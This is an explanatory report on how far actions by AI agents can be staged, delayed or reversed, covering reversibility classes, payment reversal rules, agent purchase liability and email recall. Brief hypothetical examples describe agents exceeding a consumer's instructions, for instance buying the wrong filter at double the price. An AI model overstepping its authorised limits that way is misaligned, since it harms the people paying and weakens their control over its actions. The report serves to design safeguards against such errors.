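# Which real-world actions can be staged, delayed or undone, and what that means for AI agents

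## What does it mean to stage, delay or undo an action?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, a database or a payment account. Each request it makes to a tool, such as "send this email" or "delete this file", is a tool call. Many tool calls only look something up, but others are consequential actions, which change money, data, access, legal rights, what other people know, or the physical world. People make mistakes with such actions too, so banks, software companies and legislatures have long offered ways to catch or correct them, such as drafts, waiting periods, recycle bins, refunds and rights to cancel. How much an agent can safely do alone depends partly on which of these safeguards cover its actions.

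Suppose an agent handles support for an online shop, and a customer wants a refund and wants to leave. The agent refunds the last payment through the payment processor Stripe, emails the customer a confirmation from Gmail, and deletes the customer's old record from the customer database HubSpot. It then turns out that the shop has two customers with the same name, and the agent picked the wrong one.

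The shop's options for undoing the mix-up differ for each of the three actions. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, staff can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard, not through the programming interface (API) that an agent would normally use. Once the money has reached the customer, the shop has to ask for it back. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lets users choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that they have no other way to recall a message after that. According to HubSpot's developer guide *Archive a contact*, the shop can restore a contact record within 90 days of deleting it through the API. So if someone spots the mix-up after an hour, the shop can restore the record and may still be able to cancel the refund, but it can't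 recall the email. After four months, it can't undo any of the three actions by itself.

### The timeline of an action

Every action goes through the same few steps, although some may happen at the same time. Staging an action means preparing it in full before it takes effect, so that a person or a program can inspect it. For example, an agent might leave a finished email in the drafts folder, or complete every field of a refund form without pressing the button. A delay is a fixed wait between the order to go ahead and the moment the action takes effect, during which someone can still cancel it. That moment is called the commit. After the commit there may be an undo window, a period in which someone can still reverse the action. The detection time is the time between a mistake and somebody noticing it. A delay or an undo window is useful only if it lasts longer than the detection time.

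If an agent finishes drafting a shop's email at 10:00 and gives the order to send it at 10:05, Gmail's longest "Undo Send" setting holds the message until 10:05:30. Google labels the button "Undo", but the 30 seconds are a delay, because the message hasn't been sent yet. Once it has, it can't be undone. By contrast, HubSpot deletes a record as soon as the agent gives the order, and the deletion can then be undone for 90 days.

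When an action commits depends on whose system one is watching. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds back an agent's outside effects until it has checked the whole task, and places the commit at the point where an effect becomes "durable or externally visible". A file edit commits when it moves from a scratch copy into the real workspace, and a message commits when the software dispatches it to an outside service. By that definition, the shop's email committed at 10:05:00, when the agent handed it to Gmail, even though Google could still stop it for half a minute. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) explains the general reason for this gap: a booking is one indivisible step for the caller, but the company that carries it out runs a whole workflow with stages the caller cannot see. Someone trying to catch a mistake has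 until the action commits in the other company's system, provided that they have some way to intervene there before then.

Staging catches a kind of error that cannot be found by checking each step separately. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 to spend on a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but they total €1,600, so the agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. If it had staged both bookings, it would have seen the total before either took effect. For some tasks, however, this is impossible. An agent negotiating a price cannot learn how the other side will respond without sending an offer, so it has to commit before it has the information that would have justified doing so.

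### Restoring and compensating

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally separates two meanings of "undo". An action *a* is reversible if a second action *a*⁻¹ can follow it and leave the world exactly as it was before *a*, written exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where "id" stands for no change. The paper's example is creating a file and then deleting it. An action is compensable if it has no such inverse but a further action can bring about a state that the user will accept. For example, booking a ticket is compensable if the ticket can be cancelled for a fee. A shop's refund also compensates for the original charge rather than reversing it, because the customer gets the money back but Stripe does not return the processing fee that the shop paid on the sale.

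Zhai and colleagues also prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, some cost is unavoidable. The proof is short because the definition of a compensable action already includes the cost. A more capable agent may avoid the mistake, but once it has committed the action, it faces the same cancellation fee as a less capable one. Only a change to the tools, such as a free cancellation period, lowers the fee.

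The schemes differ on email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes an erroneous notification as an action that a second message can counterbalance. That seems right for an email that gives the wrong meeting time, since a correction replaces a false belief with a true one, but not for one that contains a list of salaries, since no later message can make the reader forget it. Sending such information to an outsider is a disclosure, and anyone designing a classification has to decide whether to treat disclosure as a special case.

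### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) does treat it this way, sorting tool calls into five classes numbered R0 to R4. The plain names in the second column are enough for most purposes.

| Class | Plain name | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Running a database query that only reads |
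| R1 | Restorable | The party that acted can put the earlier state back exactly | Saving a new version of some files in Git, a version-control program |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove again, though a trace may stay behind |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unknown amount of work | Closing a browser tab that holds an unfinished form |
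| R4 | Irreversible | No later action recalls the effect or makes up for it | Delivering a message to outsiders |

A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, for a particular setting and acting party. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. Changes to access rights, passwords, service availability or physical objects go into R3 by policy, and calls the system does not recognise go into R4. The labels are still judgements, and when one of the two authors re-rated a sample of tools with AI help, about half of the ratings matched the draft labels.

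The boundary of R1, the class of restorable actions, matters most because a restorable action leaves nothing to dispute afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1. The earlier state must be fully recorded, in either a version history or a copy made before the action. The acting party must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

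Without the record, an action is usually irreversible. HubSpot offers a permanent delete as well as the ordinary one, and permanently deleted contacts cannot be restored (HubSpot, *Understand restorable and permanent contact deletions*, updated on 7 May 2026). If the shop could rebuild an adequate record from old invoices in a known number of hours, the loss would be compensable instead. The need for a record is also the easiest condition to meet in advance. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an operator may treat overwriting a private file as R1 if the system saves a copy and confirms it before the call goes ahead. If the saving fails, the call returns to its original class.

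An action is hard to undo without the authority to reverse it, even when a perfect copy of the data exists. According to HubSpot's *Restore deleted records*, restoring a deleted contact requires two permissions, one for account access and one for adding and editing users. An agent whose account can delete contacts but lacks those permissions has to find a colleague who has them.

An outsider's knowledge is the hardest obstacle to undoing an action. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4 in every setting, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Outsiders can also act on what they learn. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that sends an offer to a supplier and then withdraws it. The offer no longer stands, but the supplier has already acted on it, and the agent has no tool for undoing what the supplier did. They conclude that the only enforceable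 protection is to control whether and when outsiders can see the effect, which means staging or delaying the action.

Some calls are hard to classify because they also notify someone. With the right settings, for example, Stripe automatically emails the customer about a refund. Waghmare and Sufi class such a call by its main change and disregard the incidental notice, though they admit that a reviewer who counted every notice would assign higher classes. Their convention is probably the workable one, because so much business software sends notices that counting them would leave hardly anything below R4. However, an action labelled "restorable" may still have informed someone outside the organization.

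### Five facts about any undo

A class is only a summary, so an operator who has to rely on an undo also needs to know how long it stays available, who can perform it, what it costs, what it leaves behind, and whether a third party must agree.

Some undo periods have a fixed length, like HubSpot's 90 days, but others don't. Stripe gives no figure for the "short period of time" in which staff can cancel a card refund, so a shop cannot build a checking routine around it. Who can perform the undo matters especially for agents, because companies often build it for a person at a screen. For example, an agent can issue the card refund through the API, but a human has to open the dashboard to cancel it.

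Undoing an action tends to cost much more once it has been committed. Stripe, for example, lets a business cancel a payment for free before it completes. If the business refunds the payment afterwards, it doesn't get the original fee back and may be charged another.

It is easy to miss what an undo fails to restore, because the visible object does come back. When the shop restores its deleted contact, the notes, emails and calls return with it. The contact does not go back into any workflow, HubSpot's name for an automated series of steps such as reminders or follow-up emails. HubSpot also deletes the contact's mailing list memberships and, unlike with most other items, does not say whether they return. A restored customer might therefore stop receiving renewal notices without anyone noticing. Strictly speaking, then, what HubSpot calls a restorable delete is compensable under the five classes.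 An undo can also cause new damage, as Waghmare and Sufi found when restoring an old copy of a file wiped out a colleague's later edits.

When undoing an action requires a third party's agreement, that requirement can matter more than any other factor. Lake (2025) recounts in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that in 2020 Citigroup meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but wired about $900 million. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million. In February 2021 a federal court held that they could keep the money. An appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022, about two years after the transfer. Better records would not have shortened the dispute, because Citigroup already knew exactly what it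 had sent and to whom, and the money was in other people's accounts.

### Reversibility and severity

Severity is how much harm an action does, and reversibility is whether anyone can take it back. Severe harm and irreversibility can easily occur separately, though people often associate them. For example, if the shop's agent misspells a customer's name in a thank-you email, the act is irreversible once the customer has read it, but the harm is trivial.

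Citigroup also made a larger error that it could easily undo. In April 2024 it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, CBS News reported in *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, drawing on the Financial Times. Two employees missed the error before the payment went through. A third noticed it an hour and a half later, and the bank reversed the entry several hours after that. No money left the bank. The sum was about ninety thousand times larger than the Revlon transfer, but the error was far easier to fix because Citigroup held both sides of the entry and could reverse it without asking anyone.

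An operator who looked only at reversibility would get both cases wrong. The default policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest lets an agent take an R1 action and report it afterwards, but never lets it take an R4 action on its own initiative. The Citigroup entry comes close to R1 and the misspelt thank-you note is R4, so the agent could post the $81 trillion without asking but would have to ask before sending the note. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace limits based on severity or authorisation, and that even an action that can be compensated for may seriously harm people before the compensation arrives.

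Article 7 of the EU AI Act also treats the potential extent of a harm and how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed as separate criteria. The European Commission must weigh both before it adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk category. However, under the article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, whatever technical means of correction exist. For example, if a benefits office's system wrongly stops a payment, the office can restore the full balance a month later. But if the claimant went without medicine in the meantime, the office could not call the outcome easily reversible.

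## Which payments can be taken back after they are sent?

Citigroup could reverse its $81 trillion entry because the money never left the bank. Most payments do leave, and what the payer can do afterwards depends on the payment system. Systems differ in when a payment settles, meaning the transfer between banks is final, and in who may call the money back.

Suppose a householder tells an agent to pay a decorator's $500 invoice, and the agent instead pays another decorator with almost the same name. Nobody stole the money, and the householder did give the agent permission to pay. The householder has a good chance of getting the $500 back if the agent used a card, or a US bank transfer that someone checks within a few days. If the agent used an instant transfer, getting the money back depends on whether the recipient is willing to return it. If it sent cryptocurrency to a stranger, there is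 almost no chance of recovering the money.

### Cards: void, refund and chargeback

When an agent enters card details at a checkout, the cardholder's bank approves the payment at once, but the money normally moves a day or more later. Until it moves, the merchant can void the payment, which means cancelling it. Afterwards the merchant can only refund it, by sending the sum back as a second payment. Only the merchant can void or refund a payment, so if an agent pays the wrong decorator, the householder has to ring the firm and explain the mistake. An honest firm will usually agree to return the money or cancel the payment.

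If the firm doesn't, the householder can ask for a chargeback. The cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank through the card network, and the merchant's bank takes it from the merchant. The merchant doesn't have to agree, but the cardholder needs a ground that the network accepts. The grounds in Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* (2023) include goods or services that the merchant never provided, goods that were defective or didn't match their description, and failed travel bookings. The misdirected $500 probably fits the first ground best, because the wrong decorator won't do the work.

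Cardholders generally have 120 days to dispute a payment, and up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, according to *Dispute timeframes*, a guide for merchants by the payment processor Adyen. The longer limit exists because the 120 days can start on the expected delivery date. Under the rule described in Visa's 2021 *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, customers of bankrupt merchants had 120 days from the last date on which they expected the goods, but never more than 540 days after Visa processed the payment. If a buyer's furniture was due 200 days after processing, the buyer could dispute the payment until day 320. If it was due on day 450, the buyer would have only 90 days because of the 540-day limit.

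Mastercard's time limit for a chargeback depends on the complaint. It is 90 days for most errors in the bank's approval or at the point of sale, and 120 days for most complaints about fraud or the goods, according to *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit* by Chargebacks911, a company that handles disputes for merchants.

The merchant can contest a chargeback. Visa gives the merchant's bank 30 days to respond at each stage, according to Chargeflow, another dispute-management company, and a case that the two banks can't settle can go to arbitration. The $500 may come back to the householder and leave again weeks later if the merchant wins. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Still, a card payment counts as hard to recover by Waghmare and Sufi's test, because the payer always needs a merchant or a bank to act.

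### ACH: a short right to reverse, then a request

Many US employers pay salaries through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network in which banks exchange payments in batches. Many households and companies also use it to pay bills. An ACH payment usually settles on the same banking day or within the next two. For a few days after settlement, the payer or the payer's bank can take back certain mistaken payments without asking the recipient.

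Nacha, the association that writes the ACH rules, calls this a reversal: a second instruction, labelled "REVERSAL", that runs in the opposite direction. Under Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, it must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of the original payment's settlement date. If the $500 settled on Tuesday 1 December 2026, the deadline would be Tuesday 8 December. Someone who checks their account once a month would usually miss that deadline but would have ample time to dispute a card payment.

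The payer also needs an error from a closed list. Nacha permits a reversal if the original payment

- was a duplicate,
- went to the wrong recipient,
- was for the wrong amount,
- was one of certain payments to an employee who was leaving the job, or
- had the wrong date, meaning a debit that took money too early or a credit that delivered it too late.

The misdirected $500 fits the second item. But the list leaves out some cases that matter for agents. It doesn't cover a credit that arrives too early, so a payer whose agent pays next month's invoice today has no right to reverse it. It also doesn't cover a change of mind, and Nacha expressly rules out reversing a payment because the payer failed to fund it. The reversal must also be for the same amount as the original, so if the agent had paid the right decorator $5,000 instead of $500, the payer would have to reverse the whole $5,000 and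 then pay $500.

The recipient's bank can't reject a proper reversal just because its customer wants to keep the money, but it can return one if the account is empty or closed. It can also return an improper reversal. For a business account, it has until the second banking day after the reversal settles. For a consumer account, it has about 60 days and needs a signed statement from the customer.

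A company that lets an agent send reversals should therefore check each one against the list. Nacha reserves its heaviest penalties, up to $500,000 per occurrence, for wilful or reckless violations that involve at least 500 payments, or several payments that total at least $500,000. A badly configured agent could send 500 improper reversals in an afternoon, far more easily than a person could.

After the fifth day, or for an error that isn't on the list, the payer's bank can still ask for the money back. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* explains that since 1 October 2024 a bank has been able to request a return for any reason. Since 1 April 2025 the recipient's bank has had to answer within ten banking days, but it may refuse or merely report the status of the request. The payer's bank must promise to cover any loss the recipient's bank suffers by complying.

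Nacha doesn't want banks to use the ACH network for disputes over the quality or delivery of goods, which it leaves to the merchant and the customer. ACH therefore protects buyers much less than a card does in these disputes. If a decorator is paid $500 and does shoddy work, a customer who paid by card can take the complaint to the bank, but one who paid by ACH has to settle it with the decorator.

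### Wires and instant transfers

Banks settle each wire individually, usually on the same day, over a system such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on wires that US states have adopted, gives the sender no five-day period like the one for ACH payments. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender can cancel it only if that bank agrees, and only if the sender never authorised it, sent it twice, sent it to the wrong recipient or sent too much. The householder has one of these reasons but still needs the decorator's bank to agree. If the bank refuses and the decorator won't return the money, the householder has to sue, as Citigroup did over its Revlon wire.

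Instant transfers are as final as wires and far quicker. The US has two systems: FedNow, which the Federal Reserve runs, and RTP, which belongs to a company owned by large banks. British banks use Faster Payments, and banks in the euro area use SEPA Instant. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024), FedNow settles each payment individually, at any hour of any day, and gives the recipient full access to the money immediately. A recipient who wants to keep the $500 can move it elsewhere before the householder notices anything.

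In each of these systems the payer's bank can ask for the money back, but the request does not itself undo the payment. In FedNow, for example, the payer's bank sends a "return request", which moves no money. If the recipient's bank agrees, it sends a "payment return", which the Federal Reserve Banks class as a payment order in its own right, like an ordinary customer transfer. An ACH reversal, by contrast, is an instruction from the payer's side to take money out of the recipient's account.

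With RTP and SEPA Instant, the payer's bank may request the money back, and the bank that receives the request may refuse. In the UK, if a customer gives the wrong account details, regulation 90 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 requires the customer's bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money and the recipient's bank to cooperate. Neither bank has to refund the customer. If the attempt fails, the customer can demand the information needed to bring a legal claim.

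### Cryptocurrency

A bitcoin transfer is recorded in a shared public ledger, and recipients typically treat it as final within about an hour. After that, nobody has the authority to reverse it. The recipient can send the money back, but the sender may know nothing about the recipient except an address of random-looking characters.

Payments in stablecoins, tokens that aim to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, are slightly easier to reverse. Many issuers can freeze tokens or undo a transfer. But the law firm FBT Gibbons notes in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* that most do so only at the request of a court or government body, and that ordinary customers have no right to it. A court or government body is unlikely to make such a request over a $500 mistake.

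Some developers have built stablecoin payments specifically for AI agents. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a website can request payment from an agent, and the agent can pay immediately without human involvement. FBT Gibbons notes that the payment settles instantly and that nobody has a right to a chargeback. An operator who lets an agent choose between a card and x402 therefore also lets it choose whether a mistaken payment might be reversible.

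### Reimbursement when the money is gone

A payer can get the full sum back even if nobody recovers the original payment, as long as someone else covers the loss. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which fraudsters trick people into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The sending firm normally has five business days to reimburse the customer. It may deduct up to £100, need not pay more than £85,000 per claim, and can refuse customers who didn't take enough care, unless they were vulnerable.

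The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which set the scheme's rules, reports that victims got back £316 million in the scheme's first 18 months, up to 31 March 2026. That was 88% of the money lost in claims the scheme covers. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the customer had been careless.

The 88% covers only the 301,500 claims that qualified, out of about 438,300. The scheme excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and civil disputes, such as an argument over whether a decorator did the job properly. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counted losses more broadly and found that firms repaid 65% of them, up from 54% before the scheme. The rate at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms kept their records differently.

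The Payment Systems Regulator gives a third figure in its own summary of the evaluation, putting reimbursement of covered claims at 97%. The regulator's 88% may be lower partly because it is a share of a total that still includes the £100 deductions and the sums above the cap, which firms don't have to repay.

Very little of this money came back from the fraudsters. Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered nothing in 72% of claims. The reimbursement and recovery figures cover slightly different periods, but together they imply that for every £100 lost, victims received about £88 and the banks got back about £16. The banks paid most of the difference themselves. The scheme therefore mainly changed who bore the loss, and an instant transfer to a fraudster was still very hard to undo.

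Shifting the loss gave banks a reason to stop more scams, and the evaluation tested whether they did. Frontier collected monthly records that 23 payment firms had to supply, along with 15 survey responses and 25 interviews. It compared scams sent in the year after October 2024 with those sent in 2023, leaving out the months in between because firms were already preparing for the new rules. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent and earlier scams had the same time to be reported, and it adjusted for a yearly summer peak. On this basis, the value of scams was about 21% lower, or £73 million a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, so a fall in payments can't explain the drop.

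It is harder to establish whether the scheme caused the drop, because it applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier relies instead on two findings: the drop was steepest at the firms with the worst earlier fraud rates, and firms said in interviews that the new liability had driven their spending on fraud controls. The interviews are fairly persuasive, but the steeper drop at the worst firms is weaker evidence, because firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway.

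Frontier also can't yet count some scams, since victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it. Some fraudsters may have moved to channels that the scheme doesn't cover, such as international transfers, where losses rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier's basic estimate is that the scheme's benefits exceeded its costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. When it adds an estimate for unreported scams and attributes the whole increase in international losses to the scheme, the range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

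The regulator has seen no sign that customers have grown careless now that banks must repay them, though some people had predicted they would. But only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so the first year was a weak test. The operator of a payment agent might well know the rules and rely on them.

Such a scheme would pay nothing to the householder with the $500 mistake, even if both decorators and both banks were British, because nobody deceived anyone. It is less clear whether the scheme would apply if a fraudster deceived the agent, for instance with a forged invoice that no human reads. The scheme protects consumers who were manipulated into authorising a payment, and its definition doesn't mention software that authorises payments for them.

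### When the agent was allowed to buy but chose badly

An agent could also pay the right merchant, within budget, for something the customer doesn't want. *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, takes an example from lawyers at the firm Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, but the airline has sold what it advertised.

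Chargebacks don't work well when an AI agent buys a product that doesn't suit the buyer. If an agent orders a laptop and it arrives broken, the buyer can dispute the payment like any other customer. But if the laptop works and just has too little memory for the buyer's needs, the merchant has done nothing wrong. TinyFish notes that the card networks have no dispute category for goods that arrive as promised but were a poor choice. The buyer's best option is then the merchant's returns policy or a legal right to cancel the purchase.

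Such cases could be common. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who hadn't stated all the requirements, and the models failed 42.8% of the runs. Pass rates ranged from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. Not every failure would have led to a bad purchase, because Visa also required models to learn enough about the customer to justify their choice, to prevent them from passing by luck.

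Visa's rules for purchases by agents place the responsibility on the cardholder. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) summarises the edition of 24 October 2026. The company that provides the agent must get the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before it stores the card or acts on payment instructions. The instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set. The cardholder is then responsible for whatever the provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*). The rules create no separate procedure for disputes.

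They do require a confirmation of each order to stay available for at least 120 days, which matches the usual period for a dispute. The confirmation would help a buyer prove that the agent bought the wrong model or paid too much. It wouldn't help with the flight, because it records what the agent bought but not which alternatives it passed over or why.

An agent may also break its instructions, as in FBT Gibbons's example of a consumer who asks for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. The consumer might call the payment unauthorised. US law caps what consumers lose to unauthorised payments, and the cap depends on the type of card. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

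Regulation E covers debit cards and ACH payments. Someone who reports an unauthorised payment within two business days loses at most $50, and the cap rises to $500 after that. But Chargeflow points to an exception in the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator. If a consumer gives a card to someone, such as a relative, who then spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the card. If an AI agent counts as such a person, the consumer is liable for its overspending too. In any case, a consumer whose agent has started to overspend should tell the bank at once, since under that reading only later payments would be protected.

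Regulation Z limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. A payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who made it had "implied or apparent" authority, and nobody has tested how that applies to an agent. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance from the Bureau on AI agents under either regulation. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group for banks, concluded from a symposium with banks, merchants and technology companies that existing consumer protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments".

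In April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents, although the company runs a programme called Agent Pay that registers them. By November it had added tools for identifying agents and recording a customer's intent, but no dispute rules. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. As with the UK scheme, the customer is reimbursed without the money necessarily being taken back from the merchant.

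The industry hasn't agreed on who should fund such promises. The payment processor Worldpay says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it is largely unresolved how merchants, card-issuing banks and agent platforms should divide losses, except in cases of simple fraud. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. That would give providers the same kind of incentive the UK scheme gave banks. For now, a customer whose agent follows its instructions but chooses badly will probably have to keep the purchase unless the merchant agrees to take it back.

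### Undo windows by type of payment

The table shows what someone can do to get a payment back. The limits are those that applied in late 2026, unless the text above gives an earlier date.

| Payment and remedy | When the payment settles | Who can start it, and on what grounds | Time limit | Can the recipient's side refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card: void | It hasn't settled yet | The merchant, for any reason | Until the money moves | Yes, the merchant decides |
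| Card: refund | Usually a day or more after approval | The merchant, for any reason | Depends on the merchant and its processor | Yes, the merchant decides |
| Card: chargeback | As above | The cardholder, through the bank, on a ground the network accepts | Visa: usually 120 days, at most 540. Mastercard: usually 90 or 120 days | It can contest the claim, and the network can decide |
| ACH: reversal | Same day to two banking days | The payer or the payer's bank, for an error on Nacha's list | Five banking days after settlement | Only if the reversal is improper or the account can't cover it |
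| ACH: request for return | As above | The payer's bank, for any reason | The other bank must answer within ten banking days | Yes |
| US wire: cancellation after acceptance | Usually the same day | The sender, for lack of authorisation or certain mistakes | No guaranteed window | Yes |
| FedNow, RTP, Faster Payments, SEPA Instant: return request | Within seconds, as a rule | The payer's bank | No guaranteed window | Yes |
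| UK bank transfer: scam reimbursement | The original payment stands | A consumer, small business or charity that a fraudster deceived | 13 months to claim; payment normally within five business days | The receiving firm must bear half of a valid claim |
| Cryptocurrency: voluntary return | Instantly to about an hour | Only the recipient | None | Yes |

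## Can a sent message or a published document be recalled?

Someone who sends money to the wrong person may get it all back, but information can't be returned in the same way, because the recipient may still know what a document said after deleting it.

Suppose a company asks its agent to email a salary spreadsheet to Sam in finance, and the agent picks the wrong Sam from the address book. The company's options depend on whether the wrong Sam is a colleague or works for a supplier, and whether he has opened the file.

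### How an email leaves the sender's control

Email servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, sets out the steps. If the wrong Sam works for a supplier, they go like this:

1. The company's server looks up the supplier's domain, the part of the address after the @, to find the server that receives the supplier's mail.
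2. It connects to that server and identifies itself.
3. It gives the sender's address, to which the other server can report errors.
4. It gives the address of each recipient. If the supplier's server knows that an address doesn't exist, it refuses it.
5. It transmits the message, followed by a marker for the end of the mail.
6. The supplier's server replies that it has accepted the message.

The sixth step is the commit. Klensin calls it a "formal handoff of responsibility", because the supplier's server must now deliver the message or report that it couldn't. The message is on a machine the company doesn't control, and SMTP has no command for taking it back. Some messages pass through intermediate servers, each of which takes over responsibility in the same way.

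The fourth step often catches misspelled addresses by accident, because no such mailbox exists and the message can't be delivered. But if the agent picks the wrong Sam, the address is real and the server accepts the message.

### Gmail's delay and Outlook's recall

Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before any of these steps begin. If the user cancels in time, the supplier's server never receives anything. Outlook.com, Microsoft's consumer email service, also offers a delay of up to 30 seconds, and Microsoft says users can't recall a message after that.

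Half a minute is long enough for a person to stop an email if they notice a missing attachment just after pressing "Send". It won't help with an agent's mistake unless a person or a checking program reviews the message within that time. Google describes the feature as a button in the Gmail window, so the delay may not apply when an agent sends mail through a programming interface.

Outlook's recall feature, which companies and schools get with Microsoft 365, deletes a message that has already arrived. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that Outlook sends a recall request to the same recipients. Exchange Online, the Microsoft service that hosts the mailboxes, intercepts the request and deletes the original from each mailbox. If Exchange Online can't reach a mailbox, it keeps trying for up to 24 hours. The deletion happens on the server, so it works with any email program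 the recipient uses.

A recall normally works only under these conditions:

- The sender and the recipient belong to the same organisation, and Exchange Online hosts the recipient's mailbox.
- The message isn't too old. The limit is 365 days unless an administrator changes it, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), and administrators can choose anything from five minutes to ten years.
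- The organisation hasn't switched recall off.

Even then, recall doesn't remove every copy. If Sam has forwarded the spreadsheet by hand, the forwarded copy remains. If the company is preserving Sam's mailbox for a lawsuit, its legal team can still find the recalled message.

Microsoft gives conflicting answers on whether a sender can recall a message that the recipient has already opened. Its support page for Outlook users says this is impossible, but its page for administrators says it is possible unless the organisation has turned that option off. The administrators' page adds that the warning in Outlook's dialog box is out of date. The administrators' page is probably right, since it describes the setting that controls this.

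Until recently, a company could not recall a message sent to another organisation. Microsoft announced in *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) that this would become possible from mid-August 2026, and on 18 August Microsoft's product roadmap listed the feature as "Rolling out". It is off by default, so the recipient's organisation has to turn it on and list the outside organisations whose recalls it will honour. If the supplier has listed the company, the company can delete the spreadsheet from Sam's mailbox. The company still cannot do this if the supplier uses Gmail or Proton, as Office 365 for IT Pros notes in *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026).

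A company that lets agents write to regular partners could therefore ask those partners to list it now, while they have less reason to refuse because they haven't yet received anything they would want to keep. Citigroup had to seek the Revlon lenders' agreement after its mistake, when some of them had good reason to refuse.

Microsoft's published success rates for message recall are high, but they count all deleted copies, including ones people had already read. *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives an average of over 90%, against 40% for the older version. Microsoft lists the ability to delete read messages among the reasons for the improvement. In a later reply to readers' comments, it put the rate at 98% of "millions" of recalled messages a day. The figures are also of little use for judging recall of outside mail, which made up less than 0.02% of the failures in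 that reply, presumably because few people try to recall it.

### Deletion in chat services

WhatsApp and iMessage can let a sender remove a message from the recipient's screen as well as their own, because one company supplies the app at both ends. The limits in the table come from Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone*, Slack's *Edit or delete messages* and, for WhatsApp, Tom's Guide's *WhatsApp now lets you delete messages two days after sending them* (2022). The consumer organisation Which? rounds WhatsApp's limit to two days.

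| Service | Time limit for deletion | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2 days and 12 hours | A note that reads "This message was deleted" |
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A notice that the sender unsent a message, and the message itself on devices with older software |
| Slack, "unsend" | 15 seconds, on desktop only | A record of the deletion, if the workspace keeps one |
| Slack, ordinary deletion | None stated, but workspace owners can restrict it | The same |

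Gmail can hold an email for 30 seconds before sending it, but Slack's 15-second undo window starts after the message has appeared in the channel, so everyone there can read it until the sender removes it.

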